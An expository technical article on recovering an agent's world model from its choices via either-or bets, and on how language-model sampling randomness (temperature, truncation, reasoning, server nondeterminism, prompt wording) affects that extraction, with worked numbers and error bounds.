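# Sampling randomness in language models and the extraction of world models from stochastic policies

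## How can an agent's choices reveal its model of the world?

A world model is a set of predictions about how likely an agent is to end up in one situation if it takes a particular action in another. Some artificial agents have a world model as a separate component and use it to plan. Many others, including language models, have no identifiable component of that kind, and researchers disagree about whether they need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world directly.

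For a simple class of environments, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well on enough goals that take many steps, an outsider can work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The error shrinks as the goals get longer. Their proof includes a procedure in which the outsider sets goals and watches the agent's first move. The procedure doesn't require access to the agent's inner workings, which matters for systems whose companies keep these private.

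The result is related to two older problems. Planning derives a policy, or rule for acting, from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. The 2025 procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal.

### A delivery robot and its environment

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an environment made up of a depot, a street and a customer's door. At any moment the environment is in one state (robot at the depot, robot at the closed door, robot at the open door), and the robot picks one action (drive, ring the bell, flash its lamp). The transition probability, p, is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to a given next state s'. If the door opens on 35 rings in 100, then p = 0.35 for that combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean the full set of these probabilities,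 one for every combination. Other researchers use the term for an agent's internal picture of the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a game board.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent always knows which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and p never changes. The last condition is unrealistic for doorbells, since a real customer would lose patience well before the twentieth ring, but it fits dice, simple machines and many games much better.

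A policy specifies how an agent chooses its next action, given a goal and a history of what has happened so far. It is deterministic if it always gives one action and stochastic if it gives probabilities over several.

A goal is a condition on how events unfold. The simplest goals require some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, such as collecting the parcel, then reaching the door, then seeing the door open. Goal depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in order, which is three in this example. Goals can also be joined by "or", so that the robot can succeed by either delivering the parcel to the customer or leaving it with a neighbour.

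The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best that any policy could do. If the best possible policy completes a delivery with probability 0.80 and the robot completes it with probability 0.72, the robot's shortfall is a tenth of the best probability. Its failure rate is the largest such shortfall over all the goals in the set. Because δ is relative, a low value does not mean frequent success. On a goal that even the best policy reaches only once in a thousand attempts, a robot with δ = 0.1 need succeed only nine times in ten thousand. The definition requires only competence, which an outsider can in principle measure, and assumes nothing about beliefs or rational preferences.

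### A bet that the agent places with its first move

To estimate one transition probability, the outsider picks the transition (the closed door opening when the robot rings), a number of trials n, and a second action b that differs from the tested action a. The robot starts at the depot, where neither ringing nor flashing its lamp has any effect. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Start with k = 0 and give the agent an either-or goal, one that it can meet in two mutually exclusive ways. It may take action a first, and then, over n trials, see the transition happen at most k times. Or it may take action b first, and then, over n trials, see the transition happen more than k times.
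2. Record the agent's first action and ignore the rest.
3. Raise k by one and ask again, until the agent takes action a first.
4. Call that value of k the switch point, k*, and estimate p as k*/n.

For the robot with n = 20 and k = 6, the goal is to either ring or flash the lamp now, then ring at the closed door 20 times and get the right number of openings. If the robot starts by ringing, the door must open at most 6 of those 20 times. If it starts by flashing the lamp, the door must open more than 6 times. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a query of this form as a one-shot commitment, since the robot can't switch to the other condition after its first action.

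Both routes are the same after the first move. The robot has to ring 20 times either way, and it cannot make the door more likely to open by ringing differently, so its only real decision is which forecast to bet on.

Richens and colleagues prove that p is the only feature of the environment that affects the right decision. Because the agent can get from any state to any other and faces no deadline, a sensible policy returns to the closed door with probability 1 after every trial, whatever the streets in between are like. To prove this makes the rest of the environment irrelevant, they first add an imaginary action that takes the agent straight back to the door. An extra option cannot lower the best achievable chance of success, so the enlarged environment gives an upper limit. They then show that the agent can reach the same limit by returning to the door with its ordinary actions. Each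 trial therefore succeeds independently with probability p, and the number of successes, X, follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The best chance of success is P(X ≤ k) on the first route and P(X > k) on the second.

At k = 0, betting on "at most k" means betting that the event never happens, which is a poor bet unless p is very small. At k = n, the same bet cannot fail. The better bet switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at the median of X, the count that splits the distribution in half. The median of a binomial distribution lies within one of np, so an outsider who sees where the agent switches learns roughly what np is and, already knowing n, can estimate p.

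This is a demanding task for an agent. Each trial adds two sub-goals (reach the door and ring, then see the specified result), and the opening move adds one, so n trials need a goal depth of 2n + 1, or 41 for 20 trials. Written out formally, "at most k" and "more than k" together cover every possible order of hits and misses, which is 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences for 20 trials. Other query designs avoid listing so many sequences.

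### Twenty rings at p = 0.35

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) illustrates a later version of the theorem with p = 0.35 and n = 20, and the same numbers work for the original. The expected number of openings is 7. The chances of getting a number of openings near 7 are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet | Failure rate at which the worse bet becomes possible |
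|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than 5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | more than 6 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | at most 7 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most 8 | 0.69 |

An optimal robot flashes its lamp for every k up to 6 and rings first from 7 onwards. The switch point is 7, and 7/20 gives 0.35, which is exactly right. That is partly luck, because np happens to be a whole number here. In the algorithm that Richens and colleagues print, the estimate is (k* − ½)/n, the middle of the gap between the last "more than" and the first "at most", and this gives 0.325. (Their overview also states a formula for the median that is really the formula for the most likely count. In this example both are 7.)

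The estimate can take only n + 1 values, so it is coarse when n is small, even if the agent is perfect. The problem is worst for rare transitions. If the door opened on one ring in 100, the chance of no opening in 20 rings would be about 0.82. A perfect robot would then choose "at most 0" straight away, and the outsider would record p = 0. The robot's choice at k = 0 would change only with 69 or more trials, which means a goal depth of at least 139. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited depth need not have learned unlikely transitions, and that its policy may contain no information about them.

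### How the failure rate blurs the switch point

Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them through δ. Write F for the chance of at most k successes. An agent that takes action a first can succeed with probability F at best. If its failure rate is δ, it must also achieve at least (1 − δ) times the better of the two bets. So it can take action a only if F ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F), which rearranges to

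F ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

The same reasoning for action b gives F ≤ 1/(2 − δ). When F is between the two bounds, the agent can choose either action without breaking its guarantee. This range is centred on one half, has no width when δ = 0, and widens as δ grows.

With δ = 0.2 the band runs from 0.444 to 0.556. None of the chances in the table falls inside it, so a robot with this failure rate must switch at the same k as a perfect one. With δ = 0.5 the band runs from 0.333 to 0.667 and includes both k = 6 and k = 7. The robot may then switch to ringing first as early as k = 6 or as late as k = 8, so the estimate k*/n is 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40. These are the widest limits, because δ covers the whole attempt. If the robot sometimes gets lost on the way back to the door, those failures count toward δ and leave less room for a bad bet at the start.

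To turn the band into an error bound, Richens and colleagues use a general inequality about how far a random count can stray. For any t, the chance that X exceeds its mean by t standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + t²). The agent took action b at k* − 1, so the chance of k* or more successes is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Both statements can hold only if t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). A mirror-image argument covers switch points below the mean. The standard deviation of X is √(np(1 − p)), and dividing by n gives

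|k*/n − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − δ))).

Here n counts trials. The theorem's headline version uses goal depth, which makes the formula look different without changing its content.

For the robot, the bound is 0.107 at δ = 0 and 0.151 at δ = 0.5, while the actual errors above were zero and at most 0.05. The bound is loose, as expected of an inequality that must hold for every p, n and δ. For small δ and many trials, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper result, in which the error has one term proportional to δ/√n and another proportional to 1/n. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), only the grid spacing limits the accuracy of the estimate, so doubling the number of trials roughly halves the error.

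Under this formula, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the success possible gives the same guarantee as a perfect one if the outsider uses ten times as many trials. Richens and colleagues conclude that for any δ below 1, a large enough n makes the recovered model as accurate as one likes.

That proviso matters because an agent may not be able to keep its failure rate at the greater depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad class of agents cannot do so indefinitely. For any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and the goal will do worse than δ permits on some sufficiently deep goal. The theorem still holds at whatever depth the agent's competence reaches, and its proof uses only n goals for each transition. But one measured failure rate can't safely be extrapolated to arbitrary depth.

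Lu and colleagues also object to using a worst-case δ, because an agent that fails one goal completely has δ = 1, which makes the bound uninformative even if the agent handles every other goal perfectly. This is a fair objection to the theorem, but it is less damaging to the procedure, which gave good estimates in a 20-state test environment even though the agents there failed some goals completely.

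### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

The depth of the goals affects whether an outsider can learn transition probabilities at all, as well as how precisely. Suppose the robot faces only goals of the form "be in one of these states immediately after your next action". Richens and colleagues call an agent that is optimal for all such goals myopic. Their second theorem states that nobody can learn anything about any transition probability from its policy, so the tightest range an outsider can give for p is 0 to 1.

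For a one-step goal, an optimal deterministic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. Its policy specifies that action but not its probability of success. The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every policy is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are, so knowing the agent's policy places no limits on them.

An agent's best choices can fail to reveal transition probabilities even when no actions tie. Suppose we blend the true environment with a world in which actions make no difference, giving the true one a weight of, say, one per cent. This adds the same amount to every action's chance of hitting a given target and shrinks the differences between actions without reversing any of them, so the best action stays the best and no new ties appear. Yet the probability of a particular transition is now within one percentage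 point of its value in the blended-in world, which was arbitrary.

The either-or query avoids this problem because both of its options concern the same transition. Under a one-step goal, the robot's choice between ringing and flashing its lamp tells the outsider how two actions compare. When the robot instead chooses between "at most 6" and "more than 6", its first move only indicates which option it has chosen, and the outsider learns how p compares with a number. Raising k raises that number, and the outsider can combine the comparisons to estimate p.

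Nayebi connects the same point to the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the view that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it. A constant policy, one that does the same thing in every state, can be good enough for immediate control without being a model of anything, but it fails when a task requires coordination over many steps. How much information about the environment a policy contains therefore depends on which tasks it does well. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) argues that a policy optimal for a single reward function holds only part of the information about its environment.

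### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model. They say that they have not shown that the agent plans with its world model, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. A lookup table that listed the right first move for every query would pass the test, and the procedure would recover p from the table as easily as from a planner. The lay summary of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, makes a stronger claim, that there is "no capability without understanding". The mathematics supports this only if understanding means no more than having the probabilities recoverable from one's choices.

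The estimate also describes the true environment because the agent is guaranteed to perform well there. An agent with mistaken odds but flawless planning would switch at the wrong k, and the outsider would recover those mistaken odds. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem can be recast to cover such an agent: if it is nearly optimal under its own world model, the same procedure returns that model with the same error bound. Which reading applies in practice depends on whether one has measured the agent's success or only assumed that it acts consistently.

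An agent's choices can also understate what it knows, since it may have learned the odds and still plan badly. Examining the network's internal activations might then reveal knowledge that the either-or query misses.

The last restriction matters most for language models. Richens and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that the policy is deterministic, and their proof relies on this whenever it derives an inequality from a choice. If an outsider gives a deterministic robot the k = 6 query a hundred times, it makes the same first move every time. One answer therefore shows which bet it chooses, and the outsider can write down either F ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) or F ≤ 1/(2 − δ). A language model usually samples its answers. If it rings first in 40 runs out of a hundred and flashes its lamp first in the other 60, the outsider can't derive either inequality from any single run.

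## Where does the randomness in a language model's choices come from?

Language models write text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token and feeds it back to the network for the next step. When a model in the robot's place flashes its lamp first in 60 runs out of 100 and rings first in the other 40, most of that split arises in the draw, and whoever runs the model can change it without retraining anything. (Training matters too, since fine-tuning can make the scores so lopsided that one answer nearly always wins.)

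### Temperature and the one-token choice

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

P(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Suppose the model must answer at once with a single token, "flash" or "ring". Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

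ln(P(flash)/P(ring)) = (z_flash − z_ring)/T.

The left side is the log-odds of flashing, so temperature divides the log-odds. At T = 1, a split of 0.60 to 0.40 means odds of 1.5. Halving T doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds to 2.25 and raises the choice frequency of flashing to 0.69. Doubling T takes the square root of the odds, 1.22, and lowers the frequency to 0.55. T is positive, so dividing by it can't change the sign of the log-odds, and the same option leads at every temperature. As T approaches zero, the leader's frequency approaches 1. Software handles a setting of exactly 0 by always taking the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

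In this simple case, an outsider who only looks at which option the model picks more often doesn't need to know T, but one who uses the frequency itself does. A frequency of 0.69 could come from a fairly strong preference at T = 1 or from a preference half as strong, in log-odds, at T = 0.5.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. The formulas in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) set the probabilities of discarded tokens to zero and rescale those of the kept tokens. Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) to improve the quality of generated text. They found that sampling without discarding any tokens produced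 text much less probable than human writing, while top-k sampling and maximizing probability produced text with too little variety.

When a model is choosing between two tokens, top-p sampling keeps both if the likelier token's probability is below the threshold. If it is above, only the likelier token remains, and it is chosen every time. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, an option with a probability of 0.04 never appears. The softmax formula alone never gives a probability of exactly zero, but someone who sees only the outputs and doesn't find an option in a thousand runs can't tell whether the scores made it extremely unlikely or the software removed it. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that cutting tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of occurring in the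 true distribution of text, but this guarantee doesn't cover the tokens that were cut.

The two settings also interact. If the software applies temperature before the cut, a threshold of 0.65 does not change the 60/40 split at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of flashing rises to 0.69, which exceeds the threshold, so the model never rings.

### Why temperature can change the answer once the model reasons

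Many current models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the rule that temperature never changes the most probable choice then fails. In the query at k = 6, the better bet is flashing the lamp (more than 6 openings). Suppose the model's first reasoning step is A with probability 0.4, B with 0.3 or C with 0.3, and that nothing after this step is random. Step A, which might be a mistake that puts the expected number of openings at 6 instead of 7, leads to ringing. Steps B and C are different sound arguments that lead to flashing.

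At T = 1 the model flashes first in 60% of runs, the same split as before. Greedy decoding takes the single likeliest step, A, and the model always rings. At other temperatures the frequency of flashing is

q = 2 × 0.3^(1/T) / (0.4^(1/T) + 2 × 0.3^(1/T)).

The two answers tie when (0.4/0.3)^(1/T) = 2, which gives T = ln(4/3)/ln 2, or about 0.42.

| Temperature | Frequency of flashing, one-token answer | Frequency of flashing, after reasoning |
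|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

Temperature changes the probabilities of individual steps, whereas an answer's frequency depends on the total probability of all the routes that lead to it. Ringing has the most likely single route, but flashing has more routes. Lowering the temperature makes ringing's route more likely, while raising it towards infinity makes all three steps equally likely, so the frequency of flashing approaches two-thirds rather than one-half.

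Truncation can have the same effect. Top-k sampling that keeps two tokens would retain A and only one of B and C, giving ringing a probability of 0.57 and flashing 0.43. The effect can also occur without reasoning. If the outsider counts "Flash" and "flash" as the same answer and each has probability 0.3, against 0.4 for "Ring", the arithmetic is the same.

An outsider can't tell from a 60/40 split at T = 1 which column of the table applies, but the difference affects the estimate. With 20 trials, if a model first rings at k = 6 when it should still flash, the outsider records a switch point of 6 instead of 7, and p as 0.30 instead of 0.35.

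Real reasoning runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Writing r for a complete chain of reasoning, the frequency of an answer a is

q(a) = Σ_r P(r) × P(a | r).

Each P(r) is a product of many token probabilities, and temperature changes every one of them, so no general formula converts the frequency at one temperature into the frequency at another. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, calls this kind of text generation path-dependent, meaning that every token constrains the ones after it and that a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question at any temperature above zero. The made-up numbers above show only that greedy and majority answers can differ. An outsider has to measure how often they do for a given model and set of goals.

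### Randomness that survives at temperature zero

On ordinary servers, greedy decoding doesn't always give the same text for the same prompt, though in theory it should. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He reports sending Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and the other eight as "New York City".

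The same request can get slightly different scores at different moments because of how computers add. They store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the scores can vary with the server's load. Horace He shows that the computation repeats exactly if the whole set of requests is the same, so the variation mostly doesn't come from the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, as many engineers had thought.

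When his team replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds and the repeatable version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models.

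These tiny differences matter most for close choices. Differentiating the two-option formula shows that a small change ε in the gap between two scores moves the choice frequency q by about q(1 − q)ε/T. At T = 1, that is about ε/4 when q = 0.5 and ε/100 when q = 0.99. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tracked token probabilities across several models, chips and batch sizes, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly any near 0 or 1. This is inconvenient for the either-or queries, because those nearest the switch point are supposed to be close choices.

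At temperature zero, a shift in the scores changes the output only where two tokens nearly tie. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, therefore treats temperature 0 as greatly reducing variance, not as guaranteeing repeatability. It also notes that reasoning models are affected most, because an early divergence can grow over a long chain of thought. As a hypothetical example, if each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between runs, the chance of at least one flip over 1,000 tokens of reasoning would be 63%, although many flips would leave the final choice unchanged.

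Evidence on current reasoning models is limited. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the same task because its interface doesn't let users set the temperature. The success rate was close to 96% each time, and the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for 33 of 43 requirements. A stable average is reassuring for a benchmark, but the extraction procedure depends on individual queries, and the unstable ones may be those near the switch point.

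Watermarking may also make repeated samples less independent. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that future Claude models would embed a statistical marker in their text, and the company's *Release notes* record its extension to some older models on November 3, 2026. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, the method uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to seed the random draw. Two runs with the same preceding tokens would then get the same pseudorandom numbers at that point, so a hundred runs of one prompt may not be a hundred independent draws unless the software adds fresh randomness. Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's outputs, but that could be true even if the runs aren't independent.

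### Different wordings of the same question

The theorem's goals are formal conditions, while a language model receives them as prose. "At most 6 openings" and "fewer than 7 openings" are the same goal, but the different wording produces different scores. Reordering the options or renaming the actions also changes the scores.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures the effect on text, though only for two small, older models. When identical inputs were repeated at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the inputs, still at temperature 0, raised those shares to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a different text. These figures count any difference in the text, so they overstate how often a choice between two options would change.

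Repeating one wording many times doesn't remove this variation. Let q_w be the choice frequency for wording w, let q be its average over all reasonable wordings, and let τ be the standard deviation of q_w around q. If the outsider picks m wordings at random and runs each one r times, the variance of the observed frequency is

τ²/m + (q(1 − q) − τ²)/(m × r).

More repeats shrink only the second term. If q = 0.6 and τ = 0.1, a thousand runs of a single wording give a standard error of 0.10, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Spreading the same thousand runs over 20 wordings cuts it to about 0.03. With a single wording, the outsider would also have no warning of this error, since the runs would agree closely around the wrong value.

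### Which object counts as the policy?

The network's scores become probabilities of ringing or flashing only when combined with a temperature, a truncation rule, an allowance for reasoning and text that expresses the goal. The policy is this whole combination, and changing any part of it gives a different policy with its own failure rate. An instruction in the prompt to choose at random would also be part of the policy.

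Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent. Greedy decoding produces a nearly deterministic one, but evidence of competence gathered at the default temperature doesn't carry over to it. In the reasoning example, the sampled model makes the better bet in 60% of runs, while the greedy version always makes the worse one. An outsider who measures δ on one version and reads choices from the other has no valid error bound for either.

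Server variation can reasonably count as part of a stochastic policy if the outsider spreads the runs over busy and quiet hours. Prompt wording can be handled in two ways. One is to fix a template and treat it as part of the agent, which takes little work and suits a product that always uses the same prompt. The other is to define the policy as the average over a stated set of wordings. This average is closer to the theorem, where the goal is the condition itself rather than a sentence describing it, and it seems the better choice for general claims about what a model's behaviour reveals.

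### What outsiders can see and set in 2026

People who run an open-weight model themselves can read every score, set the temperature and truncation, and fix the seed so that the random draws repeat. Commercial interfaces offer less control, and those for reasoning models often offer very little.

Anthropic's migration guide states that requests with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k return an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models. It recommends steering the model through the prompt and adds that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users of that model can set an effort level that controls how much it reasons, but they can't switch reasoning off, and the interface omits the reasoning text by default. The *Release notes* list the same always-on reasoning for Claude Fable 5.2, launched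 on November 9, 2026, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 still has a setting that turns off reasoning before the answer. The simple one-token case is therefore unavailable for the always-on models.

Whether users can set the temperature of an OpenAI model can depend on its effort setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists six effort levels from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. Users report on the company's forum, in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when effort is "none". A later forum post extends this to more models. These are users' findings, and they can go out of date with any release. An unofficial summary from March 2026, *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, also lists temperature as unsupported on the reasoning models o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Controlling the seed matters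 less than controlling the temperature, because a seed doesn't affect how often the model picks each option.

The most useful output an interface can return is the log-probability of each token, the logarithm of the token's probability before it was drawn. For a one-token answer, a single request then gives the choice frequency, whereas an estimate from 100 samples of a 60/40 choice has a standard error of 0.05. An outsider who knows the temperature T can also calculate the frequency at any other temperature. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* includes an option to return log-probabilities with the output text, but it offers reasoning tokens only in encrypted form.

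After reasoning, though, the log-probability of the answer gives P(a | r), the chance of the answer given the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. The choice frequency q is the average of P(a | r) over all chains. Averaging P(a | r) over many runs estimates q at least as precisely as counting answers does, and much more precisely when the chains leave the answer open. When each chain settles the answer, there is no gain. In the example with steps A, B and C, every run would give a probability of 0 or 1 for flashing, so the outsider would still need many runs to find the 60/40 split.

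## Does the procedure still work when the agent's choices are random?

An outsider can't get a firm inequality from a single run of a robot that chooses at random, but can get one from how often the robot makes each first move over many runs. Cifuentes proved in February 2026 that choice frequencies are enough to recover the transition probabilities, as long as the agent's failure rate is below one half. The recovered probabilities are somewhat less accurate than those from a deterministic agent with the same failure rate.

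Once the failure rate reaches one half, no procedure can work for every agent, because the same policy can then meet the guarantee in two very different worlds.

### The estimator and its error bound

The outsider asks the same queries, but now records how often the agent makes each first move instead of a single answer. The theorem assumes these frequencies are known exactly.

Cifuentes's estimate of p is x/n, where x is the last k at which the agent flashes at least as often as it rings. Taking the last such k gives a single value of x even when the agent's preference goes back and forth, which can happen near the switch point. If the preference changes only once, x is one less than the switch point k*, because k* is the first k at which the agent prefers to ring.

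For an agent with failure rate δ < ½ on goals of depth 2n + 1, the theorem states that

|x/n − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Only L depends on δ. L is 0.69 for a perfect agent, 0.98 at δ = 0.2, 1.79 at δ = 0.4 and 3.93 at δ = 0.49, and it goes to infinity as δ approaches one half. For long goals the first term dominates, so halving the error takes about four times as many trials.

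The last term, 1/n, is there partly because x comes one step before the switch. With p = 0.35 and n = 20, a perfect robot flashes for every k up to 6, so x/n is 0.30, which is below p. Adding half a step gives 0.325, the same as the midpoint estimate in Richens and colleagues' algorithm.

### How often the agent may place the wrong bet

The proof rests on one inequality. As before, F is the chance of at most k openings. If the robot rings first with frequency q and flashes otherwise, its chance of success is at most

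qF + (1 − q)(1 − F),

the average of the two bets weighted by how often it makes them. The failure rate requires this to be at least (1 − δ) times the better bet. Suppose that "at most k" is the better bet, so F = ½ + ε for some positive ε. Solving for q gives

q ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

If the two bets are far apart, ε is large and the robot has to ring in most runs. The lower limit on q falls as ε shrinks, reaching one half at ε = δ/(2(1 − δ)). For smaller ε, the robot can favour the worse bet without breaking its guarantee. The same calculation with the roles swapped covers the values of k where "more than k" is better.

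Nayebi proves that, for an agent that plays perfectly after its first move, the failure rate on one query equals the share of runs in which it picks the worse bet, multiplied by the relative gap between the bets. The relative gap is the difference between the bets' success probabilities divided by the better bet's probability, so picking the worse bet adds less to the failure rate when the bets are close. If the better bet succeeds with probability 0.60 and the worse one with 0.40, the relative gap is a third. An agent that picks the worse bet in 30% of runs then has a failure rate of 0.10 on that query.

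Rearranging the identity gives an upper bound on the share of wrong bets. For the robot with p = 0.35, n = 20 and δ = 0.2, the bounds near the switch are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Better first move | Largest share of runs with the worse first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.118 | flash | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.245 | flash | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.417 | flash | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.601 | ring | 0.60 |
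| 8 | 0.762 | ring | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.878 | ring | 0.23 |

The cap exceeds one half only at k = 6 and k = 7, so the robot's majority choice can be wrong only at those values. Further from them, the cap falls towards 0.2 but never below it. Even at k = 20, where "at most 20 openings in 20 trials" cannot fail, the robot may bet on the impossible alternative in up to one run out of five. A deterministic robot with any failure rate below 1 could never do that.

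### The window at a failure rate of 0.2

In terms of F, the robot is free to lean either way when the chance of at most k openings is between

(1 − 2δ)/(2(1 − δ)) and 1/(2(1 − δ)),

which for δ = 0.2 means between 0.375 and 0.625. The chances at k = 6 (0.417) and k = 7 (0.601) are inside this window. At k = 5 the robot must favour flashing, and at k = 8 it must favour ringing.

The outsider's x can therefore be 5, 6 or 7. If the robot leans towards ringing at both free values, x is 5 and the estimate is 0.25. If it leans the right way at both, x is 6 and the estimate is 0.30. If it leans towards flashing at k = 7, x is 7 whatever it does at k = 6, and the estimate is 0.35. This last estimate is exactly right only because the estimator underestimates by one step, which cancels the robot's wrong choice at k = 7.

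A deterministic robot with the same failure rate has no such freedom. It must switch at k = 7, so x must be 6.

The theorem's error bound for the stochastic robot is 0.149 + 0.033 + 0.050, or about 0.23, while the largest possible error is 0.10. The bound comes from Bernstein's inequality, and its smaller terms still add a good deal at n = 20. The table compares the two kinds of agent over a range of failure rates, using x/n as the estimate for both.

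| Failure rate | Possible estimates, deterministic agent | Possible estimates, stochastic agent | Error bound for the stochastic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 or 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.36 |

### Reading the majority doubles the failure rate

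The stochastic agent at 0.2 has the same range of estimates as the deterministic agent at 0.4, and the stochastic agent at 0.1 matches the deterministic agent at 0.2. This happens for a general reason that can be derived in three lines without the binomial distribution.

Let u be the best achievable chance of success on some either-or goal. Suppose the robot flashes first with frequency q, and let v be its actual chance of success in the runs where it does so. In the other runs it succeeds with probability at most u, since nothing does better than the best. Its overall success is then at most qv + (1 − q)u, and the failure rate requires this to be at least (1 − δ)u. Rearranging gives

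v ≥ (1 − δ/q)u.

If the robot flashes at least half the time, then q ≥ ½ and so v ≥ (1 − 2δ)u, which means the chance of success after flashing is at least 1 − 2δ times the chance after ringing. An outsider could infer the same inequality from a deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ that chose to flash. So if the outsider records only the majority choice on each query, a deterministic agent with failure rate 2δ could have produced that record.

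Replacing δ with 2δ in the window for deterministic agents gives Cifuentes's window for stochastic agents. The lower edge changes from (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) to (1 − 2δ)/(2 − 2δ), which is 0.375 at δ = 0.2. The same substitution gives the upper edge.

The factor of two is the worst case, which occurs when the agent splits its choices evenly. For a 60/40 split, the inequality has δ/0.6 in place of 2δ, and for a 90/10 split it has δ/0.9, which is close to the deterministic value of δ. Randomness therefore weakens the inequality very little on queries where the observed choice frequencies are lopsided.

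Because the derivation works for any goal with two routes, the doubling carries existing results for deterministic agents over to stochastic ones. Take the bound that Richens and colleagues prove for k*/n. With 2δ in place of δ it becomes

|k*/n − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − 2δ))).

For the robot at δ = 0.2 this is 0.138, much tighter than 0.23. To get the same guarantee under this formula, a stochastic agent needs (1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) times as many trials as a deterministic one, which is a third more at δ = 0.2 and three times as many at δ = 0.4. The bound loosens quickly as δ approaches one half, where Cifuentes's version is much better. At δ = 0.49 and large n, the formula above allows an error of about 7.1 standard deviations of the observed proportion, while Cifuentes's allows about 2.8. For long goals, the two bounds are equal at a failure rate of roughly 0.3.

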